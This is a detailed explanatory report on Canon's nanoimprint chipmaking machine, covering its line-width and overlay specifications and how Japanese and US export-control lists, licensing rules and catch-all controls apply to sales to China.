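# Canon's nanoimprint lithography and Japanese and US semiconductor export controls

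## Canon's imprint machine and the EUV machines China cannot buy

Nanoimprint lithography makes the circuit pattern on a computer chip by pressing a patterned mask into liquid resist on a silicon wafer and then hardening the resist. Resist is a thin layer of resin that shields parts of the wafer during later chemical steps. Canon, the Japanese company best known for cameras and printers, launched an imprint machine for chipmaking, the FPA-1200NZ2C, on 13 October 2023.

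Most chip factories project patterns with light. The finest patterns come from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, and Chinese chipmakers cannot get them. Canon's machine has no EUV light source or projection lenses, but Canon advertises it for chips of the same generation. Export law determines whether a Chinese factory may buy Canon's machine, and the rules for lithography machines rely heavily on two measurements, line width and overlay accuracy.

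### From droplets to a hardened pattern

According to *Nanoimprint Lithography*, an industry analysis by Koch and Patel (2025), a finished chip has 50 to 100 layers, each with its own pattern. For each layer, Canon's machine works on one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, measuring 26 by 33 millimetres. An inkjet head first takes about a third of a second to lay down drops of liquid resist, in an arrangement that engineers have worked out beforehand to suit the pattern.

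The mask, a clear plate of fused silica with the circuit cut into its surface, then comes down on the drops of resist. Gas pressure behind the plate makes it bulge by about 10 micrometres, so its centre touches first and pushes surplus resist outwards. Capillary action, the effect that draws water up a thin tube, pulls the resist into the mask's grooves. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026), a slide presentation from Canon's American subsidiary, gives the imprint pressure as less than a twentieth of an atmosphere, at room temperature.

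While the resist is still liquid, the machine aligns the mask with the layer already on the wafer. Microscopes read alignment marks through the clear mask, and small actuators around its edge shift or squeeze it. *A review of nanoimprint lithography for high-volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Resnick and Choi, 2017) describes a second correction, in which an array of tiny mirrors directs heat onto chosen parts of the field so that the wafer expands slightly to fit. A flash of ultraviolet light then hardens the resist, the mask lifts off, and the wafer moves to the next field. Covering a whole wafer takes roughly 100 imprints.

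Canon's imprint machine uses ultraviolet light only to cure the resin, not to form the image. In a projection machine, light carries the pattern from a mask to the resist, and lenses (mirrors, in an EUV machine) shrink the image fourfold. Takahiro Sato, a Canon engineer interviewed for Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography*, compares the older method to "projecting shadows with light" and imprint to stamping.

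The difference has a physical consequence. With projected light, the half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) cannot shrink much below

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor for the rest of the process. Take k as 0.3, which is demanding but achievable. Immersion lithography, the most advanced method below EUV, projects 193 nm light through a film of water with an aperture of 1.35, and the formula gives about 43 nm. For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, it gives about 12 nm. Factories without EUV can go below the immersion limit by splitting one pattern over several rounds of exposure and etching, at extra cost.

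No such formula limits an imprint machine, which can reproduce whatever detail the mask carries. Its resolution therefore depends on how fine a mask can be made. Imprint masks are hard to make because their patterns must be the same size as the finished pattern. Koch and Patel estimate that the most advanced photomasks need features of roughly 40 nm at the smallest, while an imprint mask for the critical layers of an advanced chip would need features closer to 20 nm. Mask makers write a master with electron beams, which takes at least eight hours, and then imprint copies from it for daily use. A misplaced line on a copy will be misplaced by the same distance on the wafer. In Resnick's slides, three copies of one master each had placement errors of up to about 1.2 nm.

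### Line width and node names

Line width is the width of the smallest line a machine can form. If parallel wires are each 14 nm wide with 14 nm gaps between them, the pattern repeats every 28 nm. Engineers call this distance the pitch, and half of it, 14 nm, is the half-pitch.

In its launch announcement, *Nanoimprint lithography semiconductor manufacturing system that covers diverse applications* (2023), Canon gave a minimum line width of 14 nm and equated it with the "5-nm-node". It said better masks should reduce this to 10 nm, which it equated with the 2-nm node.

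A node is a generation of chip technology. Its name is a label, so nothing on a 5-nm-node chip has to measure 5 nm. Canon's own announcement describes the existing light-based machines for that node as producing 15 nm lines. Companies also disagree on how to convert line width into a node. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese mask maker, has developed an imprint mask with 10 nm lines and rates it as suitable for chips of the "1.4-nanometre" class, according to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026). Canon had matched the same 10 nm to the 2-nm node three years earlier. A headline about a "1.4 nm" mask therefore gives no measurement that an export official could compare with a threshold.

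The 14 nm figure is at least a measurement, but it describes what Canon believes the technology can do, and users have reported coarser results. According to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*, Tomohiro Iwaki, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, told a 2024 conference that imprint could manage a pitch of 40 nm, which means 20 nm lines if the lines and gaps are equal. Iwaki placed the method between EUV and the older deep ultraviolet machines. The narrowest lines in the table of mask measurements in Resnick's 2026 slides are also wider than 14 nm, at 19 nm on a master and 26 nm on a working copy. These results don't disprove Canon's claim, but they suggest that 14 nm is closer to the limit of what the machine can do than to daily practice.

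### Overlay accuracy, and the two ways of measuring it

Overlay accuracy describes how closely a machine aligns one layer with the layer beneath, and a smaller number is better. Suppose a second set of 14 nm lines should sit exactly on top of the first. If the machine places it 4 nm to one side, only 10 nm of each line's width rests on the line below, and the gap to the next line in the lower layer shrinks from 14 nm to 10 nm. An error of 7 nm halves the contact.

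DRAM, the working memory of computers, tolerates less error than NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives. In *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*, Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024) give an error budget of 15 to 20 percent of the half-pitch for some critical DRAM layers, which is 2.1 to 2.8 nm at a half-pitch of 14 nm. Resnick and Choi considered 4.0 nm good enough for NAND flash.

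Engineers measure the error at many points on a wafer and usually quote the average plus three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 99.7 percent of points fall within three standard deviations of the average. Individual points can be much worse than the quoted figure. On the best wafer in Resnick's slides, the sideways figure was 2.20 nm, but the worst point was off by 6.29 nm.

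The overlay figure also depends on which machine made the layer underneath. Same-machine overlay compares two layers from one machine. Matched overlay, which Canon's engineers call "mix-and-match", compares layers from two different machines, and it is normally larger because each machine distorts a pattern differently. Even the same-machine test is awkward for imprint because, as Resnick and Choi explain, the machine cannot print a second time over existing resist. The engineers had to remove the wafer, etch it and put it back before the second imprint.

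Chipmakers care most about the matched figure, since they rarely make all of a chip's layers on one machine. In November 2026 Canon announced a conventional light-based machine, the FPA-6400ES6a, with an overlay accuracy of 4.0 nm, but did not specify whether this was a matched or a single-machine figure. As 王 (2026) pointed out in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？*, a rival ASML model already achieves 3.5 nm on a single machine, so Canon's figure would be competitive if matched but unremarkable if measured on one machine.

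The imprint machine's specification has the same gap. Canon's product page, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists an overlay accuracy of 4 nm or less without specifying which kind. Canon's technical papers are more precise, and they start before the launch because Canon had already delivered a machine with this model number to Toshiba Memory in July 2017 (Canon, 2017). Results from 2018 followed Resnick and Choi's review, and *Nanoimprint lithography methods for achieving sub-3nm overlay* (Yamamoto, Wada and colleagues, 2021) cites them as its starting point. The next results are in *Nanoimprint system alignment and overlay* (Takabayashi, Iwanaga and colleagues, 2019). Where the table below has two numbers, they are for the two directions across the wafer.

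| Year of report | Source | Same machine | Matched to another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Resnick and Choi | under 2.2 nm | 4.0 nm |
| 2018 | cited by Yamamoto and colleagues | 2.5 nm | 3.4 nm |
| 2019 | Takabayashi and colleagues | 2.2 and 2.4 nm | 2.9 and 3.2 nm |
| March 2026 | Resnick | none given | 2.42 and 2.24 nm on average |
| June 2026 | 虎嗅网 | 1.8 nm | none given |

The matched value has clearly improved, from 4.0 nm to about 2.4 nm, and both the 2017 and 2026 results come from imprinting over a layer made by an immersion machine. The values in the same-machine column are less certain. Resnick and Choi's figure is labeled with an older model, the FPA-1100 NZ2, but its caption attributes the result to the newer one. The 1.8 nm value is unconfirmed because it comes from a news article that cites no Canon document for it.

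The overlay data in the 2026 slides is labelled "21/12/10", probably 10 December 2021, in which case the results were more than four years old when Resnick presented them. Canon's machines may do better by now, but they may also do worse in a working factory than on a demonstration wafer.

The independent analysts Koch and Patel are less impressed. They judge the advertised 4 nm overlay to be about four times too large for leading-edge chips, which implies a requirement of around 1 nm. They attribute this partly to the design of Canon's machine, which reads alignment marks only at the corners of each field, while ASML's machines read ten times as many across the whole wafer. Their verdict is compatible with Canon's data, because an overlay of 2.4 nm is good enough for flash memory and for all but the strictest part of the range that Shudo and colleagues give for DRAM, but is still far from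 1 nm.

### Why the launch raised an export question

China has no EUV machines because ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. In 2019 the government, under US pressure, let ASML's licence to ship one to a Chinese customer lapse. It has not granted another, and no other company sells a machine that Chinese chipmakers could buy instead.

Canon, a Japanese company, announced its machine less than three months after Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export list, effective 23 July 2023. The machine used none of the technology in dispute but, by Canon's account, could make the same generation of chips. Within days Shilov (2023), in *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners*, wrote that in theory it could rival EUV machines on resolution. Lim (2024), in *Canon, best known for its cameras and printers, wants to undercut ASML*,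 called it a "big question" whether Canon would be able to sell the technology to Chinese customers.

An export rule that defines forbidden machines by the wavelength of their light would not cover a machine that stamps its patterns, however fine the lines. Whether the actual rules have this gap depends on their wording.

### Lists, licences and catch-all controls

Governments control exports of sensitive goods mainly through control lists, which define goods by technical thresholds. Exporters check their products against the list and need a licence before shipping any that meet an entry. Many governments draw on shared lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree common controls on arms and on dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). Each state then writes the entries into its own law and may add more. The entries commonly cover software and technical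 know-how as well as equipment.

Whether an export control covers Canon's machine can depend on how overlay is measured. Suppose a control list covers any lithography machine with a line width of 20 nm or less and an overlay accuracy of 3 nm or less. Canon's machine meets the first condition, with a line width of 14 nm. The matched overlay result from 2017 (4.0 nm) would put it outside the entry, while the same-machine result from the same paper (under 2.2 nm) would put it inside. By 2026 both kinds of figure were below 3 nm, but the product page still listed 4 nm or less. An exporter would need to know which kind of overlay the entry means, and whether the advertised specification or the best measured performance counts. If the entry required only one of the two conditions, the line width alone would be enough to cover the machine.

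A listed machine can still be exported if the licensing office approves. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in Japan and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the United States consider the buyer, the destination and the intended use, then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. The same model may go to a factory in Texas with little trouble but never be approved for one in Shanghai. China cannot buy EUV machines because they are listed and the exporting country's government will not issue the licence.

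Under a catch-all control, a government can also require an export licence for an unlisted product because of who will use it or for what. The exporter typically needs a licence if it knows of a use that the rule names, such as weapons production, or if the authorities notify it that a particular sale requires one. This makes a catch-all flexible, but easier to evade than a list entry, which applies to every shipment of the machine to a destination it covers. A catch-all works only if someone finds out in time where the machine is really going, and a buyer can make that difficult by ordering through a trading company.

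## What Japan's export list says about imprint machines

Canon needs a licence to export its imprint machine from Japan to any country, and it already needed one when it launched the machine in October 2023. At launch, the requirement came from an entry on Japan's control list for imprint machines that can form lines of 45 nm or less. That entry is older than the 23 items Japan added in July 2023, none of which is an imprint machine. In 2025 METI added a second imprint entry with a limit on overlay accuracy, and Canon's machine now falls under that one.

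*Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) describes three layers of law. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to obtain a licence for sensitive goods. A Cabinet order lists those goods under broad headings, one of which is equipment for making or testing semiconductors. A ministerial order then sets the technical thresholds under each heading. METI can therefore bring a new kind of chipmaking machine under control by rewriting its own order, without a new law or Cabinet decision.

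### The 23 items

The 2023 amendment raised the number of categories of chipmaking equipment in the ministerial order from 10 to 33. CISTEC, Japan's export-control information centre, sorted the new items by manufacturing step in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). Eleven deposit thin films on a wafer, three clean wafers, three etch them, one heats them and one inspects EUV masks. The remaining four belong to lithography. The order itself, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), defines those four as:

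- pellicles for EUV machines (a pellicle is a thin cover that keeps particles off a mask);
- machines for making such pellicles;
- machines that coat, heat or develop resist formulated for EUV lithography;
- light-based exposure machines with a wavelength of 193 nm or more, for which 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture is 45 or less.

The 23 items also omit EUV exposure machines. METI did not need to add them because an older entry already covered exposure machines with a wavelength below 193 nm. A machine's absence from the 23 items is therefore poor evidence that Japan does not control it.

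The last item uses the resolution formula for projected light, with the process factor k fixed at 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure. An immersion machine has a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a result of about 36, so the item covers it. A "dry" machine projects the same light through air. With an aperture of 0.93, its result is about 52, so the item does not cover it. At this wavelength, a machine would need an aperture of about 1.07 to reach the threshold of 45. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the threshold falls between the dry machines and the immersion machines.

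The older entry for exposure machines uses the same formula with 0.35 in place of 0.25. It gives an immersion machine a value of about 50, which is too high for the machine to be controlled. Lowering the coefficient was enough to bring immersion lithography under Japanese export controls.

Neither version can be calculated for Canon's machine, because it has no projection lens and therefore no numerical aperture to divide by. The item also covers only optical exposure machines. Anyone who read only the 23 items could reasonably conclude that Canon had found a gap in the controls.

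### The older entry for imprint machines

The same order has an entry for imprint machines a few lines further up. Japanese Law Translation's *Ministerial Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991), the government's English version of the order as it stood in 2021, lists "imprint lithography equipment capable of producing a line width of 45 nanometers or less" in Article 6, item 17, under the label ヘ (pronounced "he"). The order labels its entries with Japanese characters instead of letters.

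METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), the notice that accompanied the 23 items, confirms that the entry predates them. It sets the old and new rules side by side, and "imprint lithography equipment" already appears in the old column as a term with its own official interpretation.

The entry was in force by 2021, though it may be much older. It probably came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the evidence is indirect. CISTEC's *２０２４年度定例のリスト改正等を含むパブリックコメントが開始* (2025), a guide to later amendments, traces the first entry of item 17 to point 3.B.1.a of the Wassenaar list. The official translation labels that entry (a) and the imprint entry (f), so the imprint entry's counterpart should be 3.B.1.f. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister in 2023, also presented the 23 items as a supplement to Wassenaar, which is consistent with the older entries coming from Wassenaar. If the imprint entry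 did come from there, other member states should have a similar 45 nm entry in their own law.

In the 2021 text, the Japanese controls cover the imprint machine, its parts and accessories, software designed for using it, imprint masks for making listed chips, and resists designed for listed imprint machines. If a Chinese factory obtained a machine, any of these other items it bought from Japan would still need an export license.

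### Overlay accuracy enters the list

In 2024 METI narrowed the control on immersion machines. Since 8 September of that year, the exposure entry has covered a machine only if it meets the 0.25 formula and has a same-machine overlay of 2.4 nm or less. As a result, the entry no longer covers an immersion machine with a same-machine overlay of 3 nm. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), the aim was to keep Japan's thresholds in line with other countries' so that exporters compete on equal terms.

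A new entry, labelled テ ("te"), set a separate overlay threshold for imprint lithography machines. It covers any such machine with an overlay accuracy of 4.0 nm or less, regardless of line width. The entry took effect on 28 May 2025, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025).

Anyone following Japanese policy in English could easily have missed this change. METI's English press release, *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange* (2025), lists eight revisions but does not mention imprint machines. It covers only the Cabinet order, whose heading for chipmaking equipment was already broad enough to include them. The imprint entry was in the ministerial order, which METI published about a week later.

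The entry was one of ten for chipmaking equipment that METI added in the 2025 amendment. CISTEC notes that most of the ten correspond to entries that the United States introduced in December 2024. For machines that inspect wafers for defects, CISTEC (2026) prints the US entry beside the Japanese one, for reference only, and the thresholds are the same, including the defect size of 21 nm. CISTEC quotes new Wassenaar wording for several other changes in the amendment, but none for these ten. The 4 nm entry therefore seems to be a product of coordination with the United States, unlike the 45 nm entry.

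It is not obvious why METI wanted a second entry, since the first already covered every imprint machine capable of fine lines. Licensing may be part of the reason. By April 2026, according to CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置（貨物等省令第６条第十七号ヘ、ヲ、エ、テ）*, the 45 nm entry expressly excluded any machine that the 4 nm entry covers. METI can therefore apply different licensing terms to the precise machines and the rest.

That April 2026 text still included both entries, with the thresholds unchanged. They may not stay there for long, as METI revised its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

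### Where Canon's machine falls

The two imprint entries combine as follows.

| | Overlay of 4.0 nm or less | Overlay looser than 4.0 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Can form lines of 45 nm or less | 4 nm entry (テ) | 45 nm entry (ヘ) |
| Cannot form lines of 45 nm or less | 4 nm entry (テ) | neither entry |

Canon's machine fell well within the 45 nm entry at its launch. Canon advertised 14 nm lines, and even the widest lines in reported results, at 26 nm, are far below 45 nm. The machine's status under Japanese law therefore doesn't depend on whether it can make 14 nm lines in daily production, though that matters a great deal to chipmakers.

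The machine has belonged under the 4 nm entry since May 2025. Canon's product page lists an overlay of 4 nm or less, which matches the threshold. METI did not specify whether the entry means same-machine or matched overlay, although it had drawn that distinction for immersion machines a year earlier. The distinction hardly matters for Canon, because its published results of both kinds have been at or below 4.0 nm since 2017.

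The only figure that casts doubt on whether the 4 nm entry applies is the worst single point on Canon's best demonstration wafer, which was off by 6.29 nm. An exporter could try to argue that overlay means the worst point and that the machine is therefore outside the entry. Canon would still need a licence, because a machine outside the 4 nm entry is no longer excluded from the 45 nm entry.

By the same reasoning, a competitor's imprint machine that formed 20 nm lines with an overlay of 8 nm would fall outside the 4 nm entry but under the 45 nm entry. A manufacturer therefore can't escape control by advertising a worse overlay figure or deliberately making the alignment system worse.

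The list applies a stricter overlay test to imprint machines than to immersion machines. An imprint machine with an overlay of 3 nm is on the list, but an immersion machine with a single-machine overlay of 3 nm falls outside the exposure entry.

### Selling one to a Chinese factory

Listed equipment needs an export licence for every destination. *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), which introduces translations of the 2023 rules by the American think tank CSIS, makes this point in response to press reports that described the rules as aimed at China. The destination still affects how hard the licence is to get.

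The default is an individual licence for each export. Exporters with good internal controls can instead apply for a bulk licence, which covers many shipments. Nakagawa and colleagues describe three kinds that matter for chipmaking equipment:

- a general bulk licence, for less sensitive goods going to a group of trusted countries that includes the United States;
- a special general bulk licence, which reaches more countries but requires a compliance programme;
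- a specific bulk licence, for repeated sales to one customer with whom the exporter has a continuing relationship.

For the 23 items, only the specific bulk licence is available for China. Everything else needs an individual licence.

One row of the licensing table in METI's May 2023 notice limits exports to China to the specific bulk licence. That row lists the 23 items and certain electron-beam machines that write circuits directly onto wafers, but not imprint machines. In the same table, imprint masks and resists qualified for the special general licence, even for export to China. METI seems at that stage to have considered imprint technology less sensitive than the 23 items, or at least not to have singled it out.

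In April 2025 METI relaxed the conditions for obtaining a specific bulk licence for imprint machines under the 45 nm entry, according to its overview, *外国為替令及び輸出貿易管理令等（重要・新興品目等）の改正の概要について* (2025). The relaxation does not mention the 4 nm entry, so on this wording it benefits machines with loose overlay but not Canon's. METI also moved some goods out of the two broader kinds of bulk licence, with the old rules applying until 28 November 2025, but the overview does not identify those goods.

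The overview does not specify which kind of bulk licence applies to the 4 nm entry either. If METI followed the pattern of the 23 items, Canon could use only a specific bulk licence for China. Such a licence requires a continuing relationship with the buyer, so a first sale to a new Chinese customer would need an individual licence anyway.

Japan's export list requires a licence to sell imprint machines to China but does not ban the sales. When METI proposed the 23 items, Nishimura said that exports to about 160 countries, including China, would need individual licences. He said this was not an embargo and that METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. He was speaking of the 23 items, but the licence requirement for imprint machines has the same legal basis, and neither imprint entry requires METI to refuse a Chinese buyer. The text of the list therefore does not show how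 likely a Chinese chipmaker is to get a licence.

### Coarse machines and the catch-all

Only the bottom right cell of the table has no list control. Manufacturers also use imprint to make optical parts, whose patterns can be much coarser than those of an advanced chip. For example, neither imprint entry covers a machine that stamps 200 nm ridges into a coating on glass and aligns them to within a micrometre.

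Classifying such a machine may be harder than the example suggests. The 45 nm entry depends on what a machine is capable of, and an imprint machine's resolution depends largely on its mask. A machine that leaves Japan with a 200 nm mask might form much finer lines with a better one, so a careful exporter would have to consider the finest mask the machine could use. However, the maker of a machine built purely for glass optics could claim that it falls outside item 17, because the heading refers to equipment for making semiconductor devices, integrated circuits or semiconductor materials. That claim would be much weaker if the machine accepted silicon wafers.

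If the machine is outside both entries, only a catch-all control can stop the sale. Japan has one catch-all for weapons of mass destruction and another for conventional weapons. Until October 2025, the conventional-weapons control was weak for exports to a country like China, because an exporter needed a licence only after METI had notified it that a particular sale required one.

METI's reform of the system took effect on 9 October 2025. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a Japanese law firm, explains that exporters selling "core items" to general countries, including China, must now check the use and the end user for themselves. If either check shows a conventional-weapons concern listed in the rules, the exporter must apply for a licence without waiting for METI to tell it to.

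The draft reform probably does not help much with a coarse imprint machine. According to CISTEC, the core items are machine tools, radio equipment for navigation, integrated circuits, aircraft and their parts, navigation instruments, and inspection equipment. An imprint machine doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups, although METI defines them by customs code and a particular model could share a code with one of them. For goods outside the groups, the conventional-weapons control on sales to China still depends on a notice from METI.

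The reform did close one route for evasion by letting METI require a licence for unlisted goods going to the trusted countries. Such exports were previously exempt from the catch-all controls. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune links this change to goods that reached Russia through such countries. METI could use the same power to stop a coarse imprint machine that a trading company in a trusted country had ordered for a buyer in China, if it learned of the order in time.

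## What US rules say, and how the three governments coordinate

Canon's imprint machine easily meets the criteria for the US control list, but a sale from Japan to China probably needs only a Japanese licence in most cases. A US licence is required only if US jurisdiction also covers goods that a Japanese company builds in Japan. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its 2024 rules for foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Some older US rules have no such exemption, and they could apply because part of Canon's imprint technology comes from Texas.

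### Three US entries for imprint machines

Each entry on the US list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3B001 covers equipment for making semiconductors, and its paragraph f.2 covers imprint machines that can produce features of 45 nm or less. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text of the list, shows the paragraph in force on 12 August 2026. The note beneath that paragraph includes nano-imprint tools among the machines covered.

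Japan's 45 nm entry has nearly the same wording as the US paragraph, f.2, which makes a common origin in the Wassenaar list more likely. The US paragraph predates December 2024, because BIS described its changes to 3B001 that month in detail and f.2 was not among them. It probably dates from 2021 or earlier, since Japan already had its version by then.

Paragraph f.2 is a type of national-security control called NS Column 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's country chart shows which destinations need a licence for each type of control. Under NS Column 2, a US exporter needs a licence for any buyer in China but not for a buyer in Japan.

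The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more imprint entries, both based on overlay accuracy. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had until 31 December to comply with the new entries.

| US entry | Imprint machines it covers | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.f.2 | features of 45 nm or less | every buyer |
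| 3B001.f.5 | overlay below 1.5 nm | every buyer |
| 3B993.f.2 | overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm | certain buyers and uses |

BIS split the overlay entries according to what it thinks the machines are for. Goods in 3B001 are used only for "advanced-node" chips or are designed specifically for them. Goods in 3B993 can help make such chips but also have legitimate uses in making older kinds, so BIS decided that they did not warrant a licence requirement for all of China or a presumption of denial.

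Advanced-node chips include flash memory with 128 or more layers and the newer generations of processors. In the same rule, BIS replaced a half-pitch test for DRAM. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced-node if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS made the change because manufacturers could pack memory more densely, for instance by stacking it, without reducing the half-pitch.

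Exporters need a licence to supply 3B993 goods to certain buyers or for certain uses. The buyers are mainly companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist, that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" for supporting China's production of advanced-node chips. The uses include making those chips and building chipmaking equipment in China.

Canon's machine fits two of the three entries. Its advertised 14 nm lines put it in 3B001.f.2, and its overlay, advertised as 4 nm or less and measured at around 2 nm, puts it in 3B993.f.2. An American exporter would need a licence under 3B001.f.2 to sell such a machine to a Chinese factory making older chips, but would not need one under 3B993 alone.

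The better reading is that the older entry, f.2, still applies and that Canon's machine needs a licence for every buyer in China whenever US law applies to the sale. When BIS wanted one entry to take precedence over another, it generally wrote an exclusion into the list. For example, 3B993 excludes some etching machines that 3B001 already covers. Neither imprint entry has such an exclusion. Japan expressly removed the overlap between its own two entries. An exporter might still argue that BIS meant the newer, more specific entry to replace f.2, because BIS said that 3B993 goods did not warrant a licence requirement for the whole country.

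Like METI, BIS did not specify whether its imprint entries mean same-machine or matched overlay. The distinction doesn't affect how Canon's machine is classified now, but it could if the machine becomes more precise. If same-machine overlay fell to 1.4 nm while matched overlay stayed at 2 nm, the machine would fall under f.5 if BIS meant same-machine overlay and under 3B993 if it meant matched overlay.

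### When US law applies to a machine built in Japan

US export rules apply to anything shipped from the United States, including a used Japanese machine. They apply to a new machine shipped from Japan only if it contains American parts or was designed or made with American technology.

Under the *de minimis* rule, US rules apply to most goods going to China if controlled US-origin parts make up more than 25 percent of the finished product's value. Controlled parts are those that would themselves need a US licence for the destination. A $20 million imprint machine with $3 million of controlled parts (15 percent) would fall below the threshold, while one with $6 million (30 percent) would exceed it. Parts specially designed for a machine in 3B001 count as controlled because that entry covers them too.

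A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing requirements to goods made abroad with particular US technology or software, or in a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology. It can apply even if a machine has no American parts. BIS created two of these rules for chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

The broader rule covers sales to any buyer in China, but only for the most sensitive equipment. Its list includes imprint machines under f.5 but not those under f.2 or 3B993. The rule therefore doesn't cover Canon's machine as long as its overlay stays above 1.5 nm.

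The other rule concerns Footnote 5 companies, and Canon's machine is within its scope. It works in four steps:

1. The machine must match one of the listed equipment entries. Both 3B001.f.2 and 3B993.f.2 are among them.
2. The machine must have a link to US technology. It is enough that it contains a chip made with equipment derived from US technology. BIS presumes that this is true of every chip, so a single chip anywhere in the machine's electronics is a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve.
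3. The exporter must know, or have reason to know, that a Footnote 5 company is involved in the sale or will receive the machine.
4. The sale must match one of the situations in which BIS requires a licence.

Exports from Japan by a Japanese company are usually exempt at the fourth step. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Countries Excluded From Certain Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment License Requirements* lists 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to restrict the equipment themselves. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance on the rules, confirms that both rules still exempted shipments from Japan in October 2026.

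The exemption depends on the place of shipment and the ownership of the exporter, so it has limits. Under the Footnote 5 rule, a machine in 3B993 would need a US licence in each of these cases:

- a Chinese-owned trading company ships it from Japan to a Footnote 5 factory;
- Canon ships it to that factory from a warehouse in Singapore;
- Canon's Chinese subsidiary, having imported it for one customer, transfers it inside China to a Footnote 5 company.

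The first case partly closes the trading-company route that weakens catch-all controls, although BIS still has to find out about the sale. The 3B993 entry matters even though f.2 already covers Canon's machine, because the licence requirement in all three cases refers to 3B993.

BIS also removed the 25 percent threshold for chipmaking equipment that contains a US-origin chip and is going to a Footnote 5 company. The same allied exemption covers this change but not the ordinary 25 percent rule, so a Japanese machine with enough controlled American content would still need a US licence for export to China.

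### Technology from Texas

Canon bought the chipmaking business of Molecular Imprints, a company in Austin, Texas, in 2014 and renamed it Canon Nanotechnologies. Engineers at the University of Texas had invented "step and flash" imprint lithography, a forerunner of the process in Canon's machine, and Molecular Imprints had commercialised it. The note to 3B001.f.2 lists step and flash tools by name.

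The US rule relevant to a Japanese machine is now called the National Security foreign direct product rule, which Export Compliance Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* traces back to 1959. It covers a foreign-made item if the item is itself under national-security controls and is the direct product of US technology sensitive enough that the recipient must give written assurances about it. An American-owned patent or an idea that originated in the United States does not by itself bring a Japanese machine under US law.

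Canon's machine meets the second condition because f.2 is a national-security entry. Whether it meets the first depends on where the technology used to build it came from. If the factory in Japan uses designs, process instructions or control software that came from Austin under those terms, the machine could be a direct product of US technology, and a sale to China would need a US licence as well as a Japanese one. If Canon's engineers in Japan developed the production technology themselves, the rule would not apply. Canon was researching imprint before it bought the Texas company, so either is possible, but a mixture of the two is more likely.

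The exemption for Japan would not help Canon here, because it applies to the licence requirements under the 2024 rules and the related changes to *de minimis*, not to those for f.2 machines that come under US law in some other way. TIMEWELL's guide lists other rules with no exemption for Japan, including one that BIS created for Huawei, which covers companies marked with Footnote 1 on the Entity List. That rule also depends on a link to US technology, so the question of the Texas technology would come up again if Canon sold to a factory working with Huawei.

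The older rule may not cover much Japanese equipment. BIS justified its 2024 rules by noting that Chinese companies were still buying foreign-made machines produced with US technology. If the older rule had already covered most of those machines, BIS would have had less need for new rules. But imprint is an unusual case because Canon bought the American maker of an earlier imprint machine, and few other Japanese chipmaking machines have a similar history.

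Canon's Texas subsidiary, Canon Nanotechnologies, would need a licence to send a Chinese factory spare parts designed for the machine or imprint masks for controlled chips, because both are on the US list. Since October 2022, BIS has also required US companies to have a licence to support the production of advanced-node chips in China, even when the equipment comes from outside the US. This would limit the help Canon Nanotechnologies could give a Chinese customer that had a machine from Japan.

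### From American rules to matching lists

The United States acted first and alone with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022. The rule restricted advanced chips, some of the equipment for making them, and the services of Americans working in Chinese chip factories. American equipment makers lost sales that Japanese and Dutch competitors could still make, and Chinese factories could replace some of the American machines with Japanese and Dutch ones.

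The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for agreeing on a common control list, was of little use because its members decide by consensus and Russia is a member. In late January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands met in Washington instead and reached an understanding that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict equipment under their own laws. The governments did not publish a text, so the only evidence of what they agreed is the rules that followed.

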